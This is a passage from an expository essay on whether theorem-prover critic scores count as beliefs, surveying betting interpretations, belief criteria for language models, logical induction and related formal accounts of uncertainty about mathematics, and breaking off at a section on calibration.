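The continuum hypothesis, or CH, states that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. As Han and van Doorn (2019) recount, Kurt Gödel proved in 1938 that CH is consistent with ZFC, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that its negation is too. So if ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes CH. Lean has different axioms, but Ebner explains in an online discussion between Lean users (Lau, Barton and Ebner, 2018) that neither CH nor its negation follows from them either.

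V* is thus 0 for both CH and its negation, however large the budget, so a critic that estimates the chance of a proof should give both a value near 0. But probabilities of truth for a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and a logical inductor ends up with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a sentence that its axioms leave open.

The independence of CH is a separate statement from CH, and it has a proof. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2021) describes one written in Lean. With a large enough budget, V* is therefore 1 for the statement that ZFC neither proves nor refutes CH.

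Truth and provability can also differ for statements much less disputed than CH. Nearly everyone who uses Lean assumes that it is consistent. If it is, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the statement that Lean is consistent is true but has no proof in Lean, although a stronger system could prove it.

Whether a statement has a proof therefore depends on the axioms. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when ZFC can prove it with the added axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite set. Their theorem does not cover CH, which concerns sets of real numbers.

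With a budget of 20, the success probability is 0 for the hard theorem, the false goal and CH, so a low score is not enough to distinguish them. Running the prover on the negation as well would help with the false goal, which has an easy counterexample, but not with the other two.

### Betting on a proof

If a critic's scores are reasonable estimates of the probability of one of these events, are they also beliefs? One well-known approach, proposed by the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, is to measure a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. Someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain. Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological reading of these numbers with a more abstract one, in which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize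 expected utility. The abstract reading is easier to apply to a program because the numbers need not correspond to anything the program feels.

A prover does something like betting when it decides how to spend its computing time. If proving a lemma would save 10 minutes and an attempt takes 4, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.4. A prover that applied this rule to its scores, whatever the two times were, would be treating the scores as probabilities. Best-first search reveals much less, because it just works on the goal with the highest score. This is like choosing a bet that pays a dollar if P is true over one that pays a dollar if Q is true. The choice suggests that P is more likely than Q, but doesn't show how likely either is.

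Whether and when a bet can be settled also depends on which event it is about. A bet that this prover will succeed within its budget is settled by the time the budget runs out. A bet that a proof exists is won if someone finds one, but no amount of unsuccessful searching shows that the bet is lost.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that bets are a poor way to discover what a language model believes, because the model cannot receive money and may not care about it. They make the same point about the Brier score, which pays a forecaster who gives an event probability x 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. Under this rule, forecasters expect to earn the most by stating their real degree of belief. The objection is weaker for value networks. The Brier payment is 1 minus the squared error, so training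 on squared error moves a network towards the forecasts that would earn the most, whether or not it cares about anything.

Recent experiments suggest that hypothetical bets can be informative about language models too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models answered 16 questions about each case, some by giving a probability and others by making a decision or saying whether to take a bet at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back.

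For the most capable models, these predictions put the held-back answers in the right order in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive performance. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often needed a higher probability to take an action when the prompt described it as a bet than when it described the same choice differently.

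None of these cases involved proofs, but the method would suit a prompted critic such as the one in VERITAS. A researcher could ask the model for the chance of completing a proof, ask whether an attempt is worthwhile at various costs and rewards, and then check whether a single probability could account for all the answers.

In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A single score from a prompted critic may therefore reflect one line of reasoning more than any stable opinion of the model.

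### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. They propose that a representation is more belief-like the better it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They had in mind patterns of activity that researchers first have to find inside a language model, whereas a value network's estimate is an explicit output.

Accuracy means being mostly right about things that the system can be expected to know. Degrees of belief should do well on a scoring rule such as the Brier score. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain the system's success. However, good results on a test set can be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a method that seemed to detect truth in a model's activations with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy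 fell to between 40% and 60%. The method had apparently picked up something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. A critic could similarly learn that the prover usually proves short goals, and look accurate until it was tested on short goals that are false.

To be coherent here, degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, cover logical combinations of statements, and stay the same when someone rephrases a statement. Language models' stated probabilities may not meet this standard. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report degrees of belief that satisfy the basic axioms. For value estimates, the requirements depend on whether the estimate is the probability that a goal is true or the probability that a prover will prove it. The goals n + k ≤ m + k and k + n ≤ k + m are either both true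 or both false, so they should have the same probability of truth. But one may be easier for a prover to prove, in which case different success probabilities are correct.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation works in every subject area. Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely for practical reasons, since people could hardly use a representation they had to decode differently for each topic. A value network has one output for all goals, so it meets the criterion at least in form. The harder requirement is that an output of 0.7 should mean the same for a goal in geometry as for one in number theory, and for goals unlike those in the training data. This is doubtful for QEDCartographer's network, which learned mainly from goals with proofs of three to five steps.

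Use is probably the easiest criterion for provers to meet. It requires the system to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing this by altering the representation and checking whether performance gets worse. Lample and colleagues in effect did this when they replaced the critic's scores with a constant 0.5, and their prover did worse.

With language models, such tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows the overall procedure that turns beliefs into text. A prover's search procedure is ordinary code, so we can read how a score affects the next step. The value network does not act on its own output, so if there is a belief here, it belongs to the prover as a whole.

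Some learning systems use values in training but not when they act. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) make this point in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* about policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the rule for choosing actions. They argue that such methods still need value to learn. A prover trained this way could have a value estimate that shaped its choice of tactics during training but no longer affected its searches. The estimate would then meet the criterion of use only weakly.

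### The score as a control signal

A sceptic could accept that a prover uses its scores but deny that they are beliefs. Perhaps a score of 0.9 is more like an instruction to search here than a claim that a proof is likely. In a similar dispute about pleasure and pain, Carruthers, in *On Valence*, defends the theory that a pleasant feeling represents something as good over the theory that it is a command ("more of this!").

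Some scores seem to be mere instructions, such as the early default of 0.95 to the power of the number of open goals. The developers would presumably have used another constant if it had led to more proofs, even though no fact about the goals would have made it more correct.

The best reply is that beliefs also guide action, so a number can steer a search and still be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein answer a related argument, that language models cannot have beliefs because they only predict text, by pointing out that the goal of a training process does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a critic meant to speed up a search may do so by estimating the chance of a proof.

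One test of whether a score does this is whether it could be wrong even when the search goes well. Suppose GPT-f gives 0.9 to a group of goals and proves 60% of them. The search may still work well, because the scores are in the right order, but the estimate is mistaken, and more training on the same labels would push it towards 0.6. No outcome could show a similar mistake in the constant 0.95.

Many scores combine a part that can be right or wrong with a part that can't. In QEDCartographer's values, the first part is the number of steps left and the second is the discount of 0.9, so the sceptic is right about the discount.

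### Predicting the prover and not the mathematics

The score may also be a belief about the wrong thing, since an estimate of success probability is a forecast of what a program will do. If the developers double the budget or improve the tactic model, the correct forecast changes even though the theorem is the same. Two critics for different provers could give the same goal 0.9 and 0.2, and both could be right. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by defining a success rate only for a theorem and a prover together.

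Still, what a program will do can be a mathematical fact. Whether a deterministic prover finds a proof within 1,000 calls follows from its code and input, so uncertainty about it is logical uncertainty. On this view, the critic's estimate does concern a mathematical fact, but that fact is about the prover's computation, not the theorem.

The estimate also gives some information about whether the statement is true. As long as Lean is sound, a statement is at least as likely to be true as the prover is to prove it, so a trustworthy score of 0.9 means that the statement is at least 90% likely to be true. Low scores are much less informative. If half of the statements of some kind are true and the prover can prove 40% of the true ones, its success probability on such a statement is 0.2. After a failed search, the probability that the statement is true drops only from 50% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%.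 This calculation requires knowing how often the prover succeeds on true statements, which the critic's score does not include.

A critic could also learn something about difficulty that holds for many provers. Chen and Li link two theorems if every prover in a certain class succeeds on them about equally often, which suggests that provers share some structure. But they define these links rather than measure them, and two theorems can be linked even if one prover succeeds on both 90% of the time and another only 20%.

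A more direct test would be to train a critic on one prover's results and see how well it predicts the successes of a very different prover. If the critic predicted these much better than simple features such as the length of the goal do, it would have learned something about the theorems themselves. If its predictions worked only for the prover it was trained on, the objection would be hard to answer.

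## Formal accounts of uncertainty about mathematics

A score can be a reasonable or unreasonable belief, whichever event it refers to. Judging whether it is reasonable requires a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet, and the ordinary laws of probability are too strict for that.

The usual argument for those laws is that a person whose betting prices break them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person would accept and that guarantees a loss. But by this argument, anyone who falls short of logical omniscience is irrational. Suppose someone offers to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the millionth decimal digit of pi is even. A bookmaker who has computed the digit knows which side to take and is certain to gain 50 cents. As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookmaker needs only one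 logical fact that the other person lacks.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement. Roughly, a person must rate B at least as probable as A only if they know that A implies B. Someone could then give n + k ≤ m + k a probability of 0.9 and k + n ≤ k + m a probability of 0.4 until they noticed that the order of addition does not matter. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman developed a related idea, in which probabilities are assigned to a limited collection of sentences and have to respect only the logical relations that limited means of proof can establish.

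These requirements are too permissive because they don't determine what the probabilities should be before anyone finds the implication, which is when a reasoner most needs them. For example, a person can be 99% sure that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 without breaking any of the relaxed laws, as long as the probabilities of the other nine digits add up to 1%.

### Coherence over every sentence

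Another approach starts from a reasoner with unlimited time and then asks how a computer could approximate it. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define the ideal as follows. Take a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A function P from sentences to probabilities is coherent if

- P(φ) = 1 for every theorem φ, and
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

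The other laws follow. For instance, the probabilities of φ and its negation sum to 1 because "φ or not φ" is a theorem. Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent P is a weighted mixture of complete theories, each of which is consistent and settles every sentence. The probability of a sentence that the axioms leave open is the total weight of the complete theories that contain it.

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a way to choose the weights, and *Inductive Coherence* uses a variant of it. The process starts with the axioms and draws random computer programs one at a time, choosing their bits by coin toss. Each program outputs a list of sentences. If the list is consistent with everything accepted so far, the process accepts those sentences, and otherwise it discards the program. The probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually accepts φ. Simple sentences tend to have higher probabilities,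 because coin tosses are more likely to produce the short programs that output them. If a 20-bit program outputs only φ, and φ is consistent with the axioms, then φ has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, because that is the chance that the program is drawn first.

No computer can run this process exactly, since no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent, but a computer can approximate it in stages. At stage n, it runs each random program for a limited time and searches for proofs of a contradiction up to a limited length. As n grows, both limits increase and the estimate for each sentence converges to its ideal probability.

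In 2013, Marcus Hutter and co-authors also wanted a reasoner's probability for a general claim, such as "this program never outputs 3", to approach 1 as the reasoner confirms more and more instances of it. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no program can even approximate probabilities that have this property, satisfy a weak form of coherence and avoid certainty about anything unproved.

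Even when a program can approximate a coherent distribution, the guarantee is weak because it concerns only the limit. A program could give every unproved lemma a probability of 0.01, or a random one, and correct each estimate when it found a proof or disproof. Its estimates for the lemmas it eventually proved or disproved would converge to the right values, but they would be useless to a prover, which needs an estimate before it has found the proof.

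Inductive coherence is an attempt to constrain the estimates along the way. It concerns endless sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, which some program can write out quickly, producing the nth in time polynomial in n (at most some fixed power of n, up to a constant). Writing a sentence down may be easy even if proving it is very hard. Let Mₙ be the estimates at stage n. They must satisfy three conditions:

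1. Mₙ of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to a limit.
3. If exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true for every n, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1.

Suppose that φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n. Then exactly one of φₙ and "not φₙ" is true, and exactly one of ψₙ and "not φₙ" is true. The sum of the estimates in each pair tends to 1, and both pairs include the estimate for "not φₙ", so the difference between the estimates for φₙ and ψₙ must tend to 0. This happens even if the proofs of equivalence grow so fast that the nth one is far too long to find by stage n.

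The stage-by-stage approximation of Demski's process satisfies all three conditions. But Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect such estimates to assign a 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being 7.

### Prices and traders

Logical induction, published later that year, does give the 10% probability, at least for digits that are hard enough to predict. It returns to the idea of a Dutch book but limits the bookmaker's computing time and allows the reasoner to lose a limited amount.

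The calculation runs in stages called "days". A deductive process supplies a growing list of proved sentences, for example all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters by day n. On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. This price is the reasoner's probability for φ, and also the amount in dollars at which anyone can buy or sell a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

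A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. A trading strategy is a rule for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if it writes down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and many are still undecided. The definition of exploitation therefore considers every "plausible world", which is an assignment of true or false to each sentence that respects logical connectives such as "and" and "not" and makes every sentence proved so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

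Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when its nine shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world. The trader is then $5 ahead and gains another 50 cents each day without limit, so it exploits the market.

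A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the theory is ZFC, and a share of the continuum hypothesis costs 20 cents and a share of its negation costs 30 cents. A trader that buys ten shares of each spends $5. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so the shares are worth $10 together. A trader that could do this every day would exploit the market without estimating whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

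A logical inductor is any computable sequence of market prices that meets the logical induction criterion. The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, which means making unlimited profit from a limited risk. A bookmaker who computes one digit of pi and makes 50 cents from it has not exploited the market, because that profit is limited.

Strategies must also be continuous, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the order. Otherwise, a trader could exploit a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. The trader would buy χ at any price below 50 cents, sell it at any other price, and profit whatever the price was. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

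### How to compute such prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm has three parts.

The market maker sets prices against a single trader whose strategy it can read in advance. Suppose that at price p the trader buys 0.6 − p shares of a sentence, where a negative number means selling. The market maker can then set the price at 0.6, where the trader does nothing. For strategies that involve many sentences, the algorithm adds each order to the corresponding price, cuts the result off at 0 and 1, and looks for prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the strategy is continuous. At these prices the trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot gain. In practice the market maker tries lists of fractions until it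 finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a set amount b. If the trader would never have lost that much, its orders stay the same.

Finally, the trading firm merges all the efficiently computable traders into one. The kth trader joins on day k in versions with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the version with limit $b has weight 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink so fast that all versions of all the traders together can lose at most $2.

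The algorithm sets prices by running the market maker against the trading firm. If some efficient trader could exploit these prices, the firm would include a version of that trader with a loss limit it never reached. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited profits, and its other traders would lose at most $2 in total, so the firm's profits would also be unlimited. But the market maker keeps the firm's profits below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

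Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the theory, that their inductor does not update its beliefs very transparently. Its beliefs are the prices at which a huge mixture of programs stops trading, so a belief may change for no reason that a mathematician would recognise.

### What the criterion implies

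The theorems below hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, if the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the theory.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.5 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at a low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 10 cents each time and never risking more than one share. The limiting prices are coherent in the sense defined above, so the prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refutable sentences to 0.

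If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. The proof uses a trader with one dollar, who spends 50 cents on the sentence when its price falls below 1/2, another 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, getting at least one share each time. If the price fell to 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for a dollar in total. Since the theory never refutes the sentence, each share is always worth a dollar in some plausible world. The continuum hypothesis and its negation must therefore both keep some probability. How much they keep depends on the inductor, but the probability of such a sentence cannot fall below a bound that gets smaller as the shortest program that outputs the sentence gets longer.

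None of this concerns the estimates before the limit. For those, the central result is provability induction. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, with the nth in time polynomial in n, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

The nth theorem is priced on day n, possibly long before the deductive process proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the theory cannot prove this in general. The theory can prove each separate statement "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, but this may take a very long time. Even so, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If these prices kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents. A critic does something similar when it gives a high score to the next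 inequality of a familiar form, though no comparable theorem supports its scores.

A logical inductor's probabilities also come to reflect relations between statements it cannot yet decide. If exactly one of k statements is provably true for each n, and a program can list them quickly, the sum of their probabilities on day n approaches 1 as n grows. For the slow program, the probabilities of the outputs 0, 1 and 2 will therefore add up to nearly 1, even if the inductor cannot determine which output is right.

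The inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, however many instances it confirms. For each n, the statement "no proof of a contradiction has at most n symbols" can be proved by checking all the short proofs, so its price on day n approaches 1. But Peano arithmetic, like Lean, cannot prove its own consistency, so the limiting price of the general statement is below 1. Logical induction therefore gives up the property of Hutter and co-authors that certainty about every instance brings certainty about the general statement.

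### Random-looking facts and calibration

Provability induction does not apply to "this digit of pi is a 7", since a sequence of such statements is a mixture of theorems and falsehoods. Here another theorem gives the 10%. Suppose that each statement in an efficiently computable sequence is provable or refutable, and consider all the ways of picking out infinitely many of them by an efficient rule, which may look at current and past prices. (The rules may also give statements fractional weights.) If the share of theorems tends to the same number p in every selection, the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, and

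Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

The example in *Logical Induction* uses digit number Ack(n, n) of pi, where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, the values for n = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out in decimal. If no efficient rule can pick out places where 7s are unusually common, the price of a bet on 7 approaches 10 cents as n grows. Nobody has proved that no such rule exists. Each price will eventually move away from 10 cents when the digit becomes known, but for large n that will take an extremely long time.

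Calibration needs a similar condition. Suppose the inductor prices infinitely many statements between, say, 0.75 and 0.85 on their own day. If the share of theorems among these statements converges, its limit lies between 0.75 and 0.85. Otherwise, the share still comes arbitrarily close to this range infinitely often, but it may lie outside the range most of the time.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a sensible reasoner looks badly calibrated. Statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each cluster has its own remote digit of pi. All the statements in the cluster are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who doesn't know the digit should give each statement a probability of 50%. But the latest cluster always contains at least 90% of the statements so far, so after a true cluster at least 90% of the statements rated 50% have been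 true, and after a false cluster at most 10% have been true. A prover's goals can form clusters too, since hundreds of subgoals may depend on the same missing lemma. A critic that looks badly calibrated on one set of problems may therefore have made only one mistake.

Feedback allows better guarantees. If an efficient program can find out how earlier statements in a selection turned out before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next one, the average difference between probability and outcome tends to 0, even in cases like the clusters. A prover that finishes one search before rating the next goal gets roughly this kind of feedback about whether its searches succeed, but not about whether the goals are provable.

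Calibration alone is a weak standard, because a forecaster whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can fix its record by assigning 80% to a few statements it knows are true. The theorems also rule out biases that an efficient rule could find within a selection of statements, provided the average error on that selection converges.

A logical inductor's prices also have no predictable drift. Today's price of φₙ approaches the inductor's current expectation of its price on a given later day. If an inductor kept expecting its probabilities for a series of conjectures to rise by 0.1 after more calculation, a trader could profit by buying early and selling late, so the current prices have to rise in advance.

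### Guarantees without deadlines

Almost all the statements above describe behavior in the limit, and none gives a bound on how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, or replace the first million days of prices with the scores of a badly trained critic, and the criterion would still hold. An experiment on a prover covers only a finite number of goals, so it cannot show whether the prover's scores meet the criterion. Researchers can still look for the kinds of error that a logical inductor avoids in the long run, such as miscalibration or predictable drift, but the theory does not specify how much error is acceptable after 10,000 goals.

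There is also no general way to compute how long prices take to converge. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence φ and any margin, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of 1 if φ is a theorem. Someone could then decide whether φ is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. If φ is a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so for a small enough margin the price would be outside that margin on some day after the computed one. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of a theory that can describe computations.

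The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, which it was not designed for. It has no way to direct its computation toward a particular question, which a prover must do.

### Does the criterion demand too much?

One objection is that logical induction sets an absurd standard for a reasoner with limited resources. No efficient trader may be able to exploit an inductor, so it must get every efficiently computable sequence right, even those with no pattern a person could recognise. For example, the binary digits of pi appear random, so it seems sensible to give "the nth binary digit of pi is 1" a probability of 1/2 until one has computed the digit. But the probability that an inductor gives the nth statement on day n has to approach the correct answer, 0 or 1, as n grows.

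The example states the theorem's requirement correctly, but the requirement is less strange than it sounds. "Efficiently computable" means computable in time polynomial in n, the number of the day. Known methods find the nth binary digit of pi within such a limit, so one program can write out a sequence of true statements, using "is 1" or "is 0" as appropriate, and provability induction applies to that sequence. A reasoner that answered 1/2 on day n would have failed to work out a digit it had time to calculate. The inductor does not need to find a pattern in pi, because it can calculate the digits efficiently.

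Known methods are too slow to compute digits much further out. For digit number 10ⁿ on day n, their running time grows exponentially with n. The Ackermann digits are even further out, which is presumably why the paper uses them. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the appropriate probability under the theory is 1/2 for each value of a binary digit, or 1/10 for each value of a decimal one. The pi example therefore does not show that logical inductors must predict facts they had no means of working out.

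The objection still has force as a point about computation time. A polynomial-time trader may take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish even when n is 10, and the algorithm has to guard against traders that slow. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the framework also works with a stricter notion of efficiency, such as linear time, which would produce faster inductors with weaker guarantees. For example, if no permitted trader could compute the digits of pi fast enough, traders might be unable to exploit a constant price of 1/2. Polynomial time need not be the right limit for a prover with a budget of 512 steps.

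### Estimates for a distribution of problems

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) sets a standard much closer to how developers train critics. Kosoy and Appel assume a source of random problems, each with a definite answer that may be infeasible to compute. An estimator is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time estimator has a mean squared error lower by more than a small margin, which shrinks to zero as the problems get larger.

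This implies a strong form of calibration, in which an optimal estimator has no substantial bias that a quick test could find. Suppose a quick test picked out half of the problems, and the estimates for those were 0.1 too low on average. Adding 0.1 to the estimates for those problems would reduce the mean squared error by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The new estimator would still be fast, so the old one cannot have been optimal.

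Training a value network on squared error has the same target, but the alternatives are a much smaller class, the same network with different parameters. Optimality also depends on the source of problems, so an estimator that is optimal for textbook exercises may be poor on research problems. Kosoy and Appel's existence results require either an extra "advice" string for each problem size or a way to generate random problems together with their answers. If the question is whether a prover succeeds, its own searches provide such problems and answers.

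### Estimates from arguments

Mathematicians often estimate things they cannot prove by assuming that events are unrelated until they find a connection. For example, a random number N near 10^100 has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime, and so does N + 2. If these events were independent, the chance that both are prime would be 1 in 230², or about 1 in 53,000. But N and N + 2 are either both odd or both even, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2 rather than the 1/4 that independence implies. This doubles the estimate to about 1 in 26,500. The chance that neither is a multiple of 3 is 1/3 rather than 4/9, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 35,000.

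In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu ask whether a general algorithm could estimate mathematical quantities from heuristic arguments. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return an estimate. A new argument could overturn the estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever one learns later. They list properties that the estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms. None of the candidates they knew of had all the properties. The main difficulty is accepting sound uses of independence without also accepting spurious arguments that can lead to almost any answer.

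If such an estimator existed, its output would come with reasons, unlike a critic's score of 0.7. A search that multiplies the scores of two subgoals treats the subgoals as independent, usually without a step at which someone could point out a connection between them.

### Rational choices without probabilities

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, defines rationality in terms of decisions. An agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it selects an option and estimates the reward it will get. Competing hypotheses, which are efficient programs, also recommend options and predict rewards. To be rational, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, until following the hypothesis has earned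 less than predicted.

Such an agent need not assign a probability to any sentence, but its valuations can imply one. For example, it may be offered a series of tickets, each of which pays a dollar if a different remote digit of pi is a 7. If it cannot predict these digits, it comes to value such tickets at 10 cents each. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, which is far less than a logical inductor needs.

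The theory suits a prover in one respect, since a prover has to choose what to do next and soon finds out whether the choice worked. A rule such as "try induction first and expect success 60% of the time" would be a natural hypothesis. But the guarantees are again asymptotic, and they concern the options the agent tries, so an agent may have no accurate estimate for a branch it never selects.

### A prover built on beliefs about statements

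All these standards apply to estimates from any source. Huang (2019), in *On Learning to Prove*, instead designs a prover around probabilities for mathematical statements themselves, using a theory by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Hintikka showed how to list all the mutually exclusive kinds of world that statements with a given number of nested quantifiers ("for every", "there is") can distinguish.

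Suppose the language has one relation, x < y. An individual x is either less than itself or not, which gives two kinds of individual. A second individual y can relate to x and to itself in eight ways, since x < y, y < x and y < y can each be true or false. A fuller description of x specifies which of the two kinds x is and which of the eight kinds of y exist, so there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 such descriptions. A description of a whole world specifies which of these 512 fit some individual in it. The number of possible world descriptions is therefore 2⁵¹², which has 155 digits, even with only two nested quantifiers.

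Huang assigns a probability to each possibility. The probability of a statement such as "every individual has one smaller than it" comes from the possibilities that fit it, and the prover can revise these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Huang deliberately allows equivalent statements to have different probabilities, because forcing them to agree would require a prover to determine which statements are equivalent, and the probabilities are meant to help build one.

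The probabilities would improve through a game in which two players take turns determining which possibilities are consistent. A program could in principle train by playing against itself, as chess and Go programs do. The resulting prover is sound if the players never assign a probability of zero to a possibility they have not refuted. It is complete, meaning that it can prove everything provable, only once the players become logically omniscient.

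Huang did not implement the game and presents the proposal as a thought experiment, because the space it needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of nested quantifiers. Treating some possibilities as indistinguishable would save space, but the prover would no longer be complete. Still, the proposal's numbers would be about what is true or consistent, unlike the scores of most current critics, which are about what one prover will do.

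### The accounts compared

| Account | What receives a probability | What is guaranteed | Computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking; Gaifman (2004) | the statements a limited reasoner considers | agreement with the logical relations the reasoner can establish | depends on how much deduction is required |
| Coherent distributions | every sentence | all the laws of probability | uncomputable; programs can approximate Demski's, but not one with the property Hutter and co-authors wanted |
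| Inductive coherence | every sentence, at each stage | in the long run, respect for equivalence and exclusivity in sequences that are quick to write out | computable, but possibly exponential or worse |
| Logical induction | every sentence, on each day | no efficient trader makes unlimited profits at limited risk; calibration and the other theorems follow, without deadlines | computable, but far too slow to use |
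| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | answers to random problems from a given source | nearly the smallest squared error possible in polynomial time | polynomial time, sometimes with an advice string |
| Heuristic estimators | a quantity, given a set of arguments | nothing yet; no candidate had all the desired properties in 2022 | unknown |
| Bounded inductive rationality | nothing directly; the agent estimates the reward of the option it chooses | in the long run, no overestimation and no neglect of hypotheses that keep their promises | slightly more than the hypotheses it tests |
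| Huang | complete descriptions of a world, up to a fixed number of nested quantifiers | soundness if no unrefuted description gets zero; completeness only with logical omniscience | space that grows faster than exponentially |

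## Calibration: do the predicted chances match the outcomes?

The calibration theorem for logical inductors holds only in the limit, but anyone with a prover's scores and a record of which searches succeeded can check whether about 70% of the goals rated 0.7 were proved. Few prover developers have published such a check.

### Brier scores and reliability tables

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and a critic that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. A reliability table groups the cases by estimate and lists how often each group succeeded. Here is one for an invented critic that gives only two different scores:

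| Score | Goals | Proved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 70% |

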